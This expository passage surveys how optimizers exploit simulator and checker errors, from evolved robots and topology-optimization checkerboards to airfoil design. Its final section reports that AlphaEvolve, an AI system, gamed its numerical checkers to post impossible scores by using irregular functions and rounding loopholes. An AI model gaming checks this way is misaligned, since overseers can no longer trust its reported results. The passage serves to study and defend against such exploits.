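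The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as five finished designs an engineer wants to compare. Some lists are safe under any model. In the paper's example of three policies, one earns a point at every step whatever state it is in, one never earns anything, and one earns points only in one of two states. Even a nonsensical model ranks these three correctly. Nobody has found a simple general test for which finite lists are safe.

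### The safe horizon

Since some misranking is nearly inevitable, the paper introduces a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the model prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ points while reality favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$ points. If that happened, the model's errors about the two policies would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them would exceed $\varepsilon$. The simulation lemma rules this out when the effective horizon is short enough. The paper calls the longest effective horizon with this guarantee the safe horizon, and gives it as

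$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \varepsilon + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance in points, $\delta$ is the worst-case model error as before, and rewards again lie between 0 and 1 per step. For a tolerance of 1 point, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A worst-case error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the horizon only about tenfold. The paper also gives a rougher but more memorable rule that a horizon shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is safe.

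This relationship between model error and horizon assumes the tolerance stays at 1 point as the plan gets longer. One point is 9% of the maximum score at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance stays at one eleventh of the maximum score instead, an error of 0.0001 allows a horizon of 1,001 steps, so the horizon grows roughly in proportion to accuracy. Whether long plans are hopeless to check or just take more effort depends partly on which tolerance suits the task.

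By Lobel and Parr's argument, a planner that stays within the safe horizon loses at most $2\varepsilon$, or 2 points out of a possible 11 in the first example. The loss can exceed $\varepsilon$ because the definition ignores pairs where the model's preference is slight, even if the real difference is larger.

### How far reality falls short of the worst case

The safe horizon is the best possible guarantee for someone who knows only $\delta$, but particular models often do much better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10, in which the policies differ in a single probability. A model with a worst-case error of 0.64 had a largest misranking of 4.35 points, about half of what the bound allows. A model with a larger error, 0.81, had a largest misranking of only 0.66 points. A third, with an error of 0.14, ranked all of the policies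 correctly, although the bound would have allowed a misranking of 5.6 points. These examples show that the size of the error is a poor guide to the harm, but they are toy cases, and a computer search picked out the two exploitable models, so they provide little evidence about typical models.

The bigger practical problem is that $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere. Suppose the maze model described earlier is wrong only at that one stretch of wall. It puts all its probability on the wrong cell there, so $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 point is 2 steps, the same as for a model that is wrong about every wall.

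A learned model's training log isn't enough to measure $\delta$, because it doesn't cover every state and action. Hansen and Wang (2026) hypothesize in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that the errors of generative world models concentrate where data coverage is thin. If so, the average error on logged data would be low while the error that determines the safe horizon was close to 1.

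An exact version of the simulation lemma replaces the worst case with the errors that a particular policy encounters. Jamieson presents it in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning. Written for a policy's overall score, it becomes

$$J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}} = \gamma \sum_{s,a} F_{\text{sim}}(s,a) \sum_{s'} \big(T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V_{\text{real}}(s').$$

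$F_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ is again how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, this time in the simulator. $T$ and $\hat{T}$ are the real and modelled probabilities of the next state, and $V_{\text{real}}(s')$ is the score the policy would earn from $s'$ in the real environment. An error at $(s,a)$ contributes nothing if the policy never takes $a$ in $s$ in simulation, or if the states the model confuses are equally valuable. This is why the maze model scores the legal 7-step route correctly.

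A low average error on logged data is weak evidence that an optimized plan's score is accurate, because in the equation the error in that score depends on the plan's own visit frequencies, not on those in the log.

### Why planning less far ahead can work better

If errors grow with the horizon, a planner might do better by ignoring distant rewards, even when those rewards count toward the real score. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by using separate discount factors for the task and the planner. The task's discount factor determines the real score, but the planner may use a smaller one to look less far ahead.

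They argue that a short horizon leaves fewer policies that a model error could make look best. At a planning discount of 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts about the next state. As the discount rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of dynamics. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. This resembles the optimizer's curse, with policies as the options.

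Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the real loss from planning with horizon $h$ when the task's horizon is $h_{\text{task}}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least $1-p$:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; (h_{\text{task}} - h) + 2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_h|}{p}}.$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the number of times the data samples each state–action pair, and $|\Pi_h|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon $h$. The first term accounts for the loss from short-sighted planning and falls as $h$ rises. The second accounts for the loss from model error, which rises with $h$ and falls with more data.

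The bound explains the trade-off but is far too loose to use for choosing a horizon. For 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples per state-action pair and a task horizon of 100, its lowest value at 95% confidence is 99.8 points, out of a largest possible loss of 100. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random problems of this size, with a task discount of 0.99, and built models from 5 to 50 recorded runs of 10 random steps each. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, averaging between 0.4 and 0.65, which is an effective horizon of under 3 steps compared with the task's 100.

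These problems favor short-sighted planners because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so an early choice soon stops mattering, and every state offers some reward. In a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, a planner that looks 3 steps ahead can't find a 7-step route. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study the loss from short-sighted planning when the model is accurate, and find that it depends on the structure of both the rewards and the dynamics.

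Shortening a planner's horizon until it falls within the safe limit has the same drawback. The guarantee then covers only the short-horizon score. If the task's value lies further ahead, shortening the horizon replaces simulator error with a misspecified objective.

Even with an accurate simulator, a shorter horizon can still help if the planner is limited to a small number of simulated runs. Jiang and colleagues tested a tree-search planner on RockSample, a benchmark planning problem whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. They gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs per decision and tried search depths of up to 20 steps. In each case an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

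To choose a horizon in practice, they split the data into three parts, planned in a model built from two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model built from the third. On the random problems, this method came close to the best fixed discount for each data size, while no single fixed discount did well at every size. The method works on these problems because the model errors come from small samples, and each part of the data is a different sample. An error that all the models share would go undetected, as it did in Bastani and colleagues' straight-line example.

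A single horizon for the whole task is also crude when a model is accurate in some places and inaccurate in others. Methods that train on short simulated rollouts, which are common with learned models, often use a single horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead sets a horizon for each state, based on the largest cumulative model error around it, and learns those errors from experience. In its experiments, policies learned more efficiently than with the baselines, which included both planning with a model and learning without one.

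## Evolved robots and errors in physics engines

Error bounds limit how far a simulated score can be from the real one, but they don't show how a search turns a particular error into a high score. Evolutionary robotics has some of the clearest examples of this, because researchers traced several impossible movements to the arithmetic that produced them. Lehman and colleagues collected many of these cases, including the twitching swimmers and the aircraft brake described earlier.

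### Energy from twitching

Sims's first simulator used the explicit Euler method, the simplest way of computing motion in steps. At each step, the program calculates a body part's velocity and acceleration and assumes that both stay constant until the next step. This assumption is nearly true for slow movements, but in fast vibrations it creates energy from nothing.

Consider a body part on a springy joint, vibrating without friction. Its displacement from rest is $x$, its velocity is $v$ and its frequency is $\omega$ radians per second. Each simulation step lasts $h$ seconds. The spring accelerates the part by $-\omega^2 x$, so the explicit Euler method computes

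$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n.$$

The part's energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. When we substitute the new position and velocity, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$E_{n+1} = \big(1 + (\omega h)^2\big)\,E_n.$$

A real frictionless part would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains some at every step. If $\omega h$ is 0.1, the gain is 1% per step. After 100 steps, which is less than two full vibrations, the part has 2.7 times its starting energy. A part that vibrates twice as fast has 50 times its starting energy by then, and one that vibrates three times as fast has more than 5,000 times. Even with steps half as long, the first part still ends up with 1.6 times its starting energy over the same simulated time.

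Water resistance works against this gain. Suppose drag removes 1% of the part's energy per step. The energy is then multiplied by an average of $1 - 0.01 + (\omega h)^2$ per step. When $\omega h$ is below 0.1, the part slows down, as it should. When $\omega h$ is 0.2, it gains 3% per step and has 19 times its starting energy after 100 steps. A threshold like this would explain why the method worked well for typical motion, as Lehman and colleagues report, but failed for fast motion. It would also explain why the swimmers twitched *small* parts, since a lighter part on the same spring vibrates faster. Sims's creatures moved their joints with simulated muscles, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't describe any actual swimmer.

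If the program instead computes the new velocity first and uses it to update the position, the energy of a frictionless part with $\omega h = 0.1$ fluctuates by about 10% but doesn't build up. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, update positions in this order. Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step length accordingly.

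### A free push from the floor

Sims also found a bug in how his simulator handled collisions. Creatures he was evolving to jump could launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way.

Contact is hard to simulate because solid objects shouldn't overlap, yet the program checks for overlap only once per time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered this problem while evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator chose a time step for each robot, using shorter ones for robots with many cells because it treated them as less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which got long time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between checks and the program pushed them back up, making the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

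We can estimate the size of such a push by treating the floor as a spring, which is a common way to simulate contact. Suppose a cell weighing 10 grams is just touching the floor at one check and moving down at 1 metre per second, so that its kinetic energy is 0.005 joules. With steps of 10 milliseconds, it is 1 cm below the surface at the next check. If the floor has a stiffness $k$ of 200 newtons per metre, the energy of a spring compressed to that depth $d$ is

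$$\tfrac{1}{2}k d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 200 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01 \text{ joules}.$$

A real spring would have taken this energy from the cell by slowing it down. The simulated cell passed through that centimetre without slowing, so it has the spring's energy as well as its own, 0.015 joules in total. If the spring then releases all of its energy, the cell leaves the floor at 1.7 metres per second and rises three times as high as it would after a perfect bounce.

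With steps of 1 millisecond, the cell sinks only 1 mm and gains 2%. The factor is again $1 + (\omega h)^2$, where $\omega$ is now the frequency at which the cell would vibrate on the floor's spring. In both cases, the simulator adds energy because it applies the force from the start of a step for the whole step. Cheney's simulator was especially easy to exploit because the step length $h$ depended on the robot's body, so evolution could lengthen the step by removing cells.

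Hiller and Lipson used a different rule to set the time step in a similar type of simulator, based on the stiffest connection between cells and the mass of the cells it joins. Their rule keeps $\omega h$ below about 0.16, which would limit the gain in the example to about 2.5%, as long as the floor contact is no stiffer than that connection. A very stiff floor would require very short steps, so they made the floor only as stiff as the cell touching it, which they acknowledge allows "significant floor penetration in some cases".

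The simulator's developers built it for automated design, which requires many runs, and they caution that its collision handling isn't meant to support scientific conclusions about how two soft bodies interact. A person reading a result can take that warning into account, but an optimizer that receives only the score can't.

### An aircraft brake with no recorded force

In Feldt's simulation, a landing aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the evolved program controls the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft while putting little stress on the plane, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

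The exploit began with a program that produced an enormous braking force. When the hook caught the cable, the calculated force exceeded the largest number the computer could store. According to Lehman and colleagues, the stored result sometimes rolled over to zero, just as a counter that can store whole numbers up to 65,535 returns to 0 when one more is added. The scoring rule then counted the landing as stress-free and gave it a perfect score.

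Modern floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, usually overflow differently. A result that is too large becomes "infinity", and subtracting infinity from infinity gives a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value exceeds a limit returns false, so a scoring rule that deducts points only when the force exceeds a limit would deduct nothing.

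The twitching error grows gradually as movements get faster, so a careful tester might notice it early. An overflow has no effect until the number becomes too large, and then the answer is completely wrong. Feldt could have tested his simulator on thousands of ordinary landings without finding the problem. He suspected the simulator because evolution succeeded too quickly, even for heavy bombers, and he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. He continued the experiment after discovering the error, and Feldt (1998) reports evolving 80 brake controllers and testing them on 10,000 cases.

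### Walls, atoms and exploding robots

Exploits also turned up in widely used software. In the video game NERO, players train simulated robots by evolution and place walls around them to teach them to avoid obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the game's commercial engine.

The physicists whose search for carbon structures put every atom at one point had also trusted their simulator, an energy model that Lehman and colleagues describe as well vetted. Presumably no one had tested it on atoms in the same place, because no physicist would propose such a structure.

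Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis write that simulated robots commonly "explode" during evolution. The joints come apart and send the main body off at high speed, which earns a high score when the score is based on distance. Over the years, they tried three open-source physics engines, ODE, Bullet and Dart. None was notably more accurate than the others, and all produced robots that behaved differently in reality. Earlier, Taylor and Massey (2001) rebuilt Sims's system with an off-the-shelf engine and discussed the shortcomings of such engines in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*.

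### False contacts in current simulators

Contact still causes large errors in the simulators that researchers use to compare robot policies. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated a failure on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks that runs on the physics engine PhysX. In a task where a robot has to put a can in a basket, a policy called LingBot-VA placed the can correctly and let go. The can then shot out of the basket at 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it.

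PhysX had reported an overlap between the can and the thin wall of the basket where there was none. Across 99 such events, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. The engine removes an overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which would move the object at 5.4 metres per second, close to the measured velocity change of 4.36 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlap to a fixed threshold in the distance calculation, below which the engine treats a small triangle as having no area. With the much smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on the five most affected tasks, up from 89.

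The false contacts usually made the policy look worse than it was. On those five tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's failures contained one, but so did 19 of its successes. Zhou and colleagues replayed these 19 trials with the same robot actions and a gentler separation of the overlapping objects, and 10 of them failed. About 5% of the successes that the benchmark had counted on these tasks therefore failed once the violent push was gone. (The replay can't show whether the policy would have recovered by acting differently.)

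This study documents a simulator error rather than an exploit, because nobody in it was searching for plans that exploit the false contacts. However, a training process that rewards simulated success would reinforce the 10 lucky throws along with the real placements. The error appeared in about 23% of trials on the five tasks with thin-walled containers but only about 1% of trials on the other 45 tasks, so training that moved a robot towards thin walls could make the error more common.

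Zhou and colleagues found another error that looks easier to exploit. In the RoboLab benchmark, objects sometimes stuck to a gripper after it had opened. An automatic check flagged 179 of 4,800 trials. The researchers inspected 20 of these by eye and confirmed that in 10, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. A policy that could trigger this error reliably could carry objects without grasping them.

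Changing the engine replaces these errors with others. MuJoCo, another widely used engine, separates overlapping objects gradually. In a test with the can in 300 positions, MuJoCo threw it out in 5% of them, compared with 91% for PhysX under RoboTwin's settings. But softer contact causes other problems. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes running the same policy for a four-legged robot in two simulators. In Isaac Gym, the robot's body swung from side to side, and in MuJoCo its feet slid across the floor while it stood still. Adjusting MuJoCo's friction reduced the sliding and the measured error, but only by giving the feet an unrealistic grip.

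Some researchers now expect exploitation from the start. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) describes teaching humanoid robots to move by copying videos of people. The training reward includes two penalties "to discourage exploiting simulator physics".

### Patching the simulator and searching again

Most of these researchers responded to an exploit by fixing the simulator and running the search again. This worked for Sims, whose creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. It also worked in NERO, where the robots started walking around the walls. Cheney and colleagues needed several changes. They added damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum number of cells and adjusted the rule for choosing the step length.

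It didn't work for the carbon project, where the physicists gave up after the search exploited their patched model too.

One likely reason for the difference is how much each patch covered. A better method of computing motion reduces the error for every creature, including those that haven't evolved yet, and conservation of energy provides a simple test of whether it worked. Ruling out overlapping atoms removes one kind of impossible structure, but the model may be unreliable for many others. The physicists might have needed anywhere from one more patch to hundreds.

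A patch may need several attempts even when it targets the right problem. Charles Ofria was studying programs that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

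Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main environment. This helped, but programs then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by measuring copying speeds in the main environment, instead of predicting them from the test, and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

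A patch can also damage parts of the simulator that worked. Zhou and colleagues tried limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects. Applying the limit briefly around a false contact rescued many correct placements, but when they left it on for entire trials, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%. Correcting the threshold that caused the false contacts barely changed the policy's results on 39 other tasks, where it succeeded in 719 of 780 trials, compared with 721 before.

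A patched simulator may still have exploitable errors even if a random search finds none. Suppose someone draws 1,000 plans at random and finds no exploit. If 0.3% of all plans were exploits, a sample of that size would contain at least one about 95% of the time, so the true share is probably below 0.3%. But a later search of 10,000 random plans could still find about 30. An optimizer could find more, because it concentrates on plans that score well.

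### Search as a debugging tool

Lehman and colleagues classify several of these stories as "unintended debugging" and point out that the exploits helped researchers find errors that would otherwise have stayed in their software. The search is useful for debugging because it runs without supervision, tries inputs that no human tester would think of, and returns a specific plan that reproduces the fault.

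The Atari game Q\*bert is a good example of how thorough such a search can be. An evolutionary algorithm found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the points pile up, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing the game for decades, and even its original developers didn't know about the bug. (The task here was to score points in that very game, so the plan really worked. A simulator bug is different because the plan fails when someone carries it out elsewhere.)

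Feldt's experience with the brake led him to use evolution deliberately as a tool for software engineers. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and how the requirements conflict. Feldt (2002) then built a system, described in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, that searches for revealing tests of a program while a developer is still writing it. In a case study, the system found faults in both the program and its specification.

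When a search for high scores is used as a debugger, however, it mainly finds errors that raise the score. If a simulator wrongly throws a can out of its basket, an optimizer will tend to avoid that basket, and the developers may conclude that the task is hard. Developers sometimes find such errors anyway. In one project, evolving a controller for a robot arm suddenly took five times as long as before. The researchers watched the arm and saw it whipping its elbow around to turn its whole body, because a change to the simulator had disabled the main motor.

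Researchers also have to recognise an exploit when it happens. Lehman and colleagues advise them to watch their simulated solutions regularly, which is enough to catch an exploding robot or a creature that flies. Watching is less reliable for the errors in PhysX, because the false contact lasts for a single physics step between two frames of video. A viewer sees the can fly out but not what launched it, so Zhou and colleagues had to record every physics step to find the cause.

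Strange results aren't always errors. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a solution to a logic problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. They tested it on every possible case, expecting to find a bug in the scoring, but it passed them all. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Another team asked for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk without its feet touching the ground, which they thought was impossible. The evolved robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Patching the simulators to forbid anything surprising would have ruled out both solutions.

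### How common is simulator exploitation?

These cases are good evidence that searches exploit simulator errors and of how they do it. Most accounts come first-hand from the researchers involved, and the explicit Euler calculation shows that at least one of the mechanisms follows from the mathematics. But the cases are poor evidence of how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, and nobody sent in searches where the simulator worked fine. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only six of the 32 are about bugs, and three of those involve simulated physics. The other 26 cover misspecified objectives, valid but unexpected solutions and parallels with biology.

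There is also a bias in the other direction, since most exploits never appear in a paper. Researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. From years of experience in the field, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis call exploding robots common, but they don't give a count.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A survey on simulator exploitation would also need questions about how many searches each person ran, how large the searches were, and whether anyone checked the winning plans. Without the last question, a simulator with unnoticed exploits would look the same as one with none.

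## Engineering codes, numerical checkers and learned design predictors

Optimizers can exploit even simulators that don't model motion. Engineers use programs to predict how stiff a bracket will be, and mathematicians use programs to check whether a proposed shape or function meets a list of conditions. Both kinds of program make approximations, and optimizers have found designs that score well only because of those approximations.

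### Checkerboards in structural optimization

Topology optimization is a method for choosing where to put material in a part. The engineer specifies the available space, the loads and a limit on the amount of material, and the program searches for the stiffest layout. It divides the space into a mesh of small cells, called finite elements, each of which should end up either solid or empty. It predicts the stiffness of a layout by calculating how far the corners of the cells move under the load, and it estimates the movement inside each cell by interpolating between its corners.

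The resulting designs often contained areas where solid and empty cells alternated in a checkerboard pattern. In their survey *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, Sigmund and Petersson (1998) credit two papers with disproving the earlier belief that these areas were some kind of optimal fine-grained material. In one of them, *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, Díaz and Sigmund (1995) compared the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness was artificially high.

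Stretching a checkerboard evenly shows where the extra stiffness comes from. Every interior corner touches two solid cells, diagonally opposite each other. In a mesh of square cells with nodes only at their corners, the two solid cells pull on that corner with equal force in opposite directions. The forces cancel, so the program calculates that the corner stays where the even stretch put it and that each solid cell carries as much load as it would inside a solid block. Half of the cells are solid, so the checkerboard's calculated stiffness is half that of the block, which is the most that any arrangement of that much material could have. In reality, the solid cells meet at points with no width, and in ideal elasticity theory such joints provide no stiffness.

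A common technique for producing solid-and-empty designs increases the advantage this error gives to checkerboards. The program allows intermediate densities during the search, but gives a cell of density $\rho$ only $\rho^p$ times the stiffness of a solid cell. With $p = 3$, material spread evenly at half density has an eighth of the solid stiffness. A checkerboard uses the same amount of material but is credited with half the solid stiffness, so it appears four times as stiff. Unlike the rare bug described earlier, which affected one plan in a thousand, this error is available in every part of every design, and a search that improves a layout step by step will move towards it.

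### Better elements and filters

The most direct remedy is to improve the simulator. Unlike cells with four calculation points, cells with eight or nine can represent how a solid cell deforms near its corners. Sigmund and Petersson report that these cells mostly prevent checkerboards in an older formulation of the problem. In the formulation with $\rho^p$, they work only if $p$ is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. At that power, evenly spread half-density material has about 20% of the solid stiffness, which suggests that simulations with the better cells still overestimate a checkerboard's stiffness at roughly that level. The better cells also take considerably more computing time.

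Sigmund's filter changes the search instead. At each round, the program calculates a sensitivity for every cell, meaning how much the score $f$ would change if the cell had slightly more material. The filter replaces the sensitivity of cell $k$ with a weighted average over nearby cells:

$$\widehat{\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_k}} = \frac{1}{\rho_k \sum_i H_i}\sum_i H_i\,\rho_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_i}, \qquad H_i = r_{\min} - \text{dist}(k,i).$$

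The sums include only cells within a distance $r_{\min}$ of cell $k$, and closer cells get more weight. When $p = 3$, a nearly empty cell in a checkerboard has a sensitivity close to zero, so an unfiltered search leaves it empty. The filter gives the cell a share of its solid neighbours' sensitivities and divides by the cell's own low density. The resulting value is large, so the search puts material back.

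The filter therefore steers the search away from checkerboards without correcting their predicted stiffness. Sigmund and Petersson called rule-of-thumb fixes "dubious" because such methods produce the pictures people want to see without anyone knowing which physical problem is being solved. They still ranked the filter among the two most promising approaches because it gave good results, was easy to program and took little computing time. *Filters in topology optimization* (Bourdin, 2001) later supplied some of the missing theory by showing that, with a related filter that averages the densities themselves, an optimal design exists and finite-element approximations converge.

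Many commercial programs hide checkerboards by automatically smoothing the final image, which turns them into plausible grey areas. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because the false stiffness has already affected the rest of the design during the search. In the example with $p = 3$, the smoothed area would have a quarter of the stiffness calculated for it during the search.

An engineer who suspects a checkerboard can keep the design fixed, split each cell into four and recalculate the stiffness. The solid squares can then deform near their corners, so the predicted stiffness drops. Repeating the search on the finer mesh is a much weaker test, because the search can produce a finer checkerboard whose predicted stiffness is also too high.

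Finer meshes also lead to a problem unrelated to simulator error. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam optimized with 600 cells and again with 5,400, and the second design has far more small bars and holes. The extra holes are a real improvement, because replacing a few large holes with many small ones generally makes a structure more efficient for the same amount of material. There is no best design, because a finer one can always improve on it, and the designs eventually become too fine to manufacture. The engineer therefore has to limit fine detail, and a filter with a fixed $r_{\min}$ also does this by removing bars thinner than a chosen width. Because the same filter addresses problems caused by a wrong simulator and by an incomplete objective, engineers can't tell from its success which of the two was at fault.

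### Airfoils tuned to a single flight condition

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed by hand in 1987 for *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft. An optimization program changed the airfoil's surface by adding sine waves, adjusting the size of each wave to minimize drag at one lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed. With no limits on the shape, the program soon produced a wing too thin to build. Drela then fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and back edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch.

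With 40 adjustable parameters, the search cut drag at the chosen lift coefficient by a reported 13% (the drag values printed in the paper give 16%). But when Drela calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, the improvement almost vanished a short distance from the chosen value, and farther away the new airfoil had more drag than the original. Adding parameters narrowed the range of lift coefficients over which the new airfoil was better.

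The cause was a small bump on the wing. At low speeds, air flowing smoothly over the wing can separate from the surface, become turbulent and reattach further back, leaving a bubble of slow air underneath. Mixing in this bubble adds drag, which the bump reduced by filling the bubble. But the bubble moves as the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed an even bigger bubble. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent too early, and the wing soon stalled.

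Drela then had the program minimize a weighted average of drag at two lift coefficients, and it produced an airfoil with two bumps. With six lift coefficients and 90 parameters, it produced six bumps. These bumps were less harmful than the single bump, and the six-bump airfoil may have been slightly better than the original over part of the range, though it would have been hard to build. Drela called it a "rather silly" solution that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen.

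The simulator probably didn't cause the bumps, although they look like simulator exploitation. The same program that predicted low drag at the chosen condition also predicted the high drag at other conditions when Drela ran it there. Drela blames the way he posed the problem and says the optimizer solved it correctly. Nobody built these airfoils for the paper, so some of the predicted drag reduction could also have come from errors in the airflow model. A more accurate model would not have removed the bumps, but more test conditions would have helped even with the existing one.

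Drela found the same pattern on an airfoil for higher speeds, the RAE 2822. Optimizing it at Mach 0.74, or 74% of the speed of sound, reduced drag by 37% at that speed but increased it considerably at lower speeds. Including four speeds in the score produced an attractive improvement on the original airfoil, although small bumps remained at each of the four speeds. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes another approach, minimizing drag at one Mach number while constraining it at another, which avoided the usual increase at lower speeds.

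Drela suggests that the number of conditions tested should grow in proportion to the number of design parameters, since each extra parameter lets the search exploit smaller features of the flow. The problem is similar to simulation optimization bias, where a plan tuned to a few sampled simulators scores better on them than on the whole family. Testing more conditions takes more computation, because each needs its own airflow calculation. Using fewer parameters reduces the computation but may rule out the best designs, and Drela knew of no general way to choose the right number.

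### Loopholes in numerical checkers

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites computer programs and a separate checker scores the results. The best programs go into the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.

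In Georgiev and colleagues' usual setup, the language model writes a program that searches for a solution, typically for a fixed time such as 100 seconds, so one call to the model can lead to millions of scored candidates. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the checker instead of solving the problem.

It happened on the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function $f$ that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

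$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how much the function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, at the shift where they overlap least. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The checker estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

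A simpler example is a program that estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 1,000 fixed points. Someone submits an irregular function that equals 100 within a millionth of each point and 0 everywhere else. The program returns an area of 100, but the spikes cover only 0.2% of the interval, so the true area is 0.2.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are flat except for jumps at evenly spaced positions. This removes the need for estimation. The overlap between a step function and its shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so a checker can find the exact minimum by checking only those shifts. On related problems, this setup improved every previous bound. In one case, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from about 0.889 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps, though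 other researchers had reached about 0.902 in the meantime. That function was also highly irregular, so a strange appearance alone is poor evidence of an exploit.

Rounding is another source of loopholes. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so adding $10^{-17}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. A checker that requires a function to stay non-negative can therefore miss a slightly negative value. Georgiev and colleagues compared two checkers on a problem that depends on where a function last changes sign. The fast one, which they describe as "leaky", rounded numbers, while the slower one used rational arithmetic, which stores every number as an exact fraction.

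In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the distances differed by too little for the checker to detect. Exact arithmetic closes this loophole. Interval arithmetic is an alternative for conditions such as "this value is positive". It stores each number as a range that is certain to contain the true value, and the checker accepts a candidate only if the whole range passes. A range from $-10^{-12}$ to $3 \times 10^{-12}$ would fail, even though its midpoint is positive.

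A checker can safely allow small errors when a proof shows that they can be removed. The kissing-number problem asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its arrangements could contain tiny overlaps, but a proof guaranteed that an arrangement without overlaps existed nearby if the total overlap was below about $10^{-20}$.

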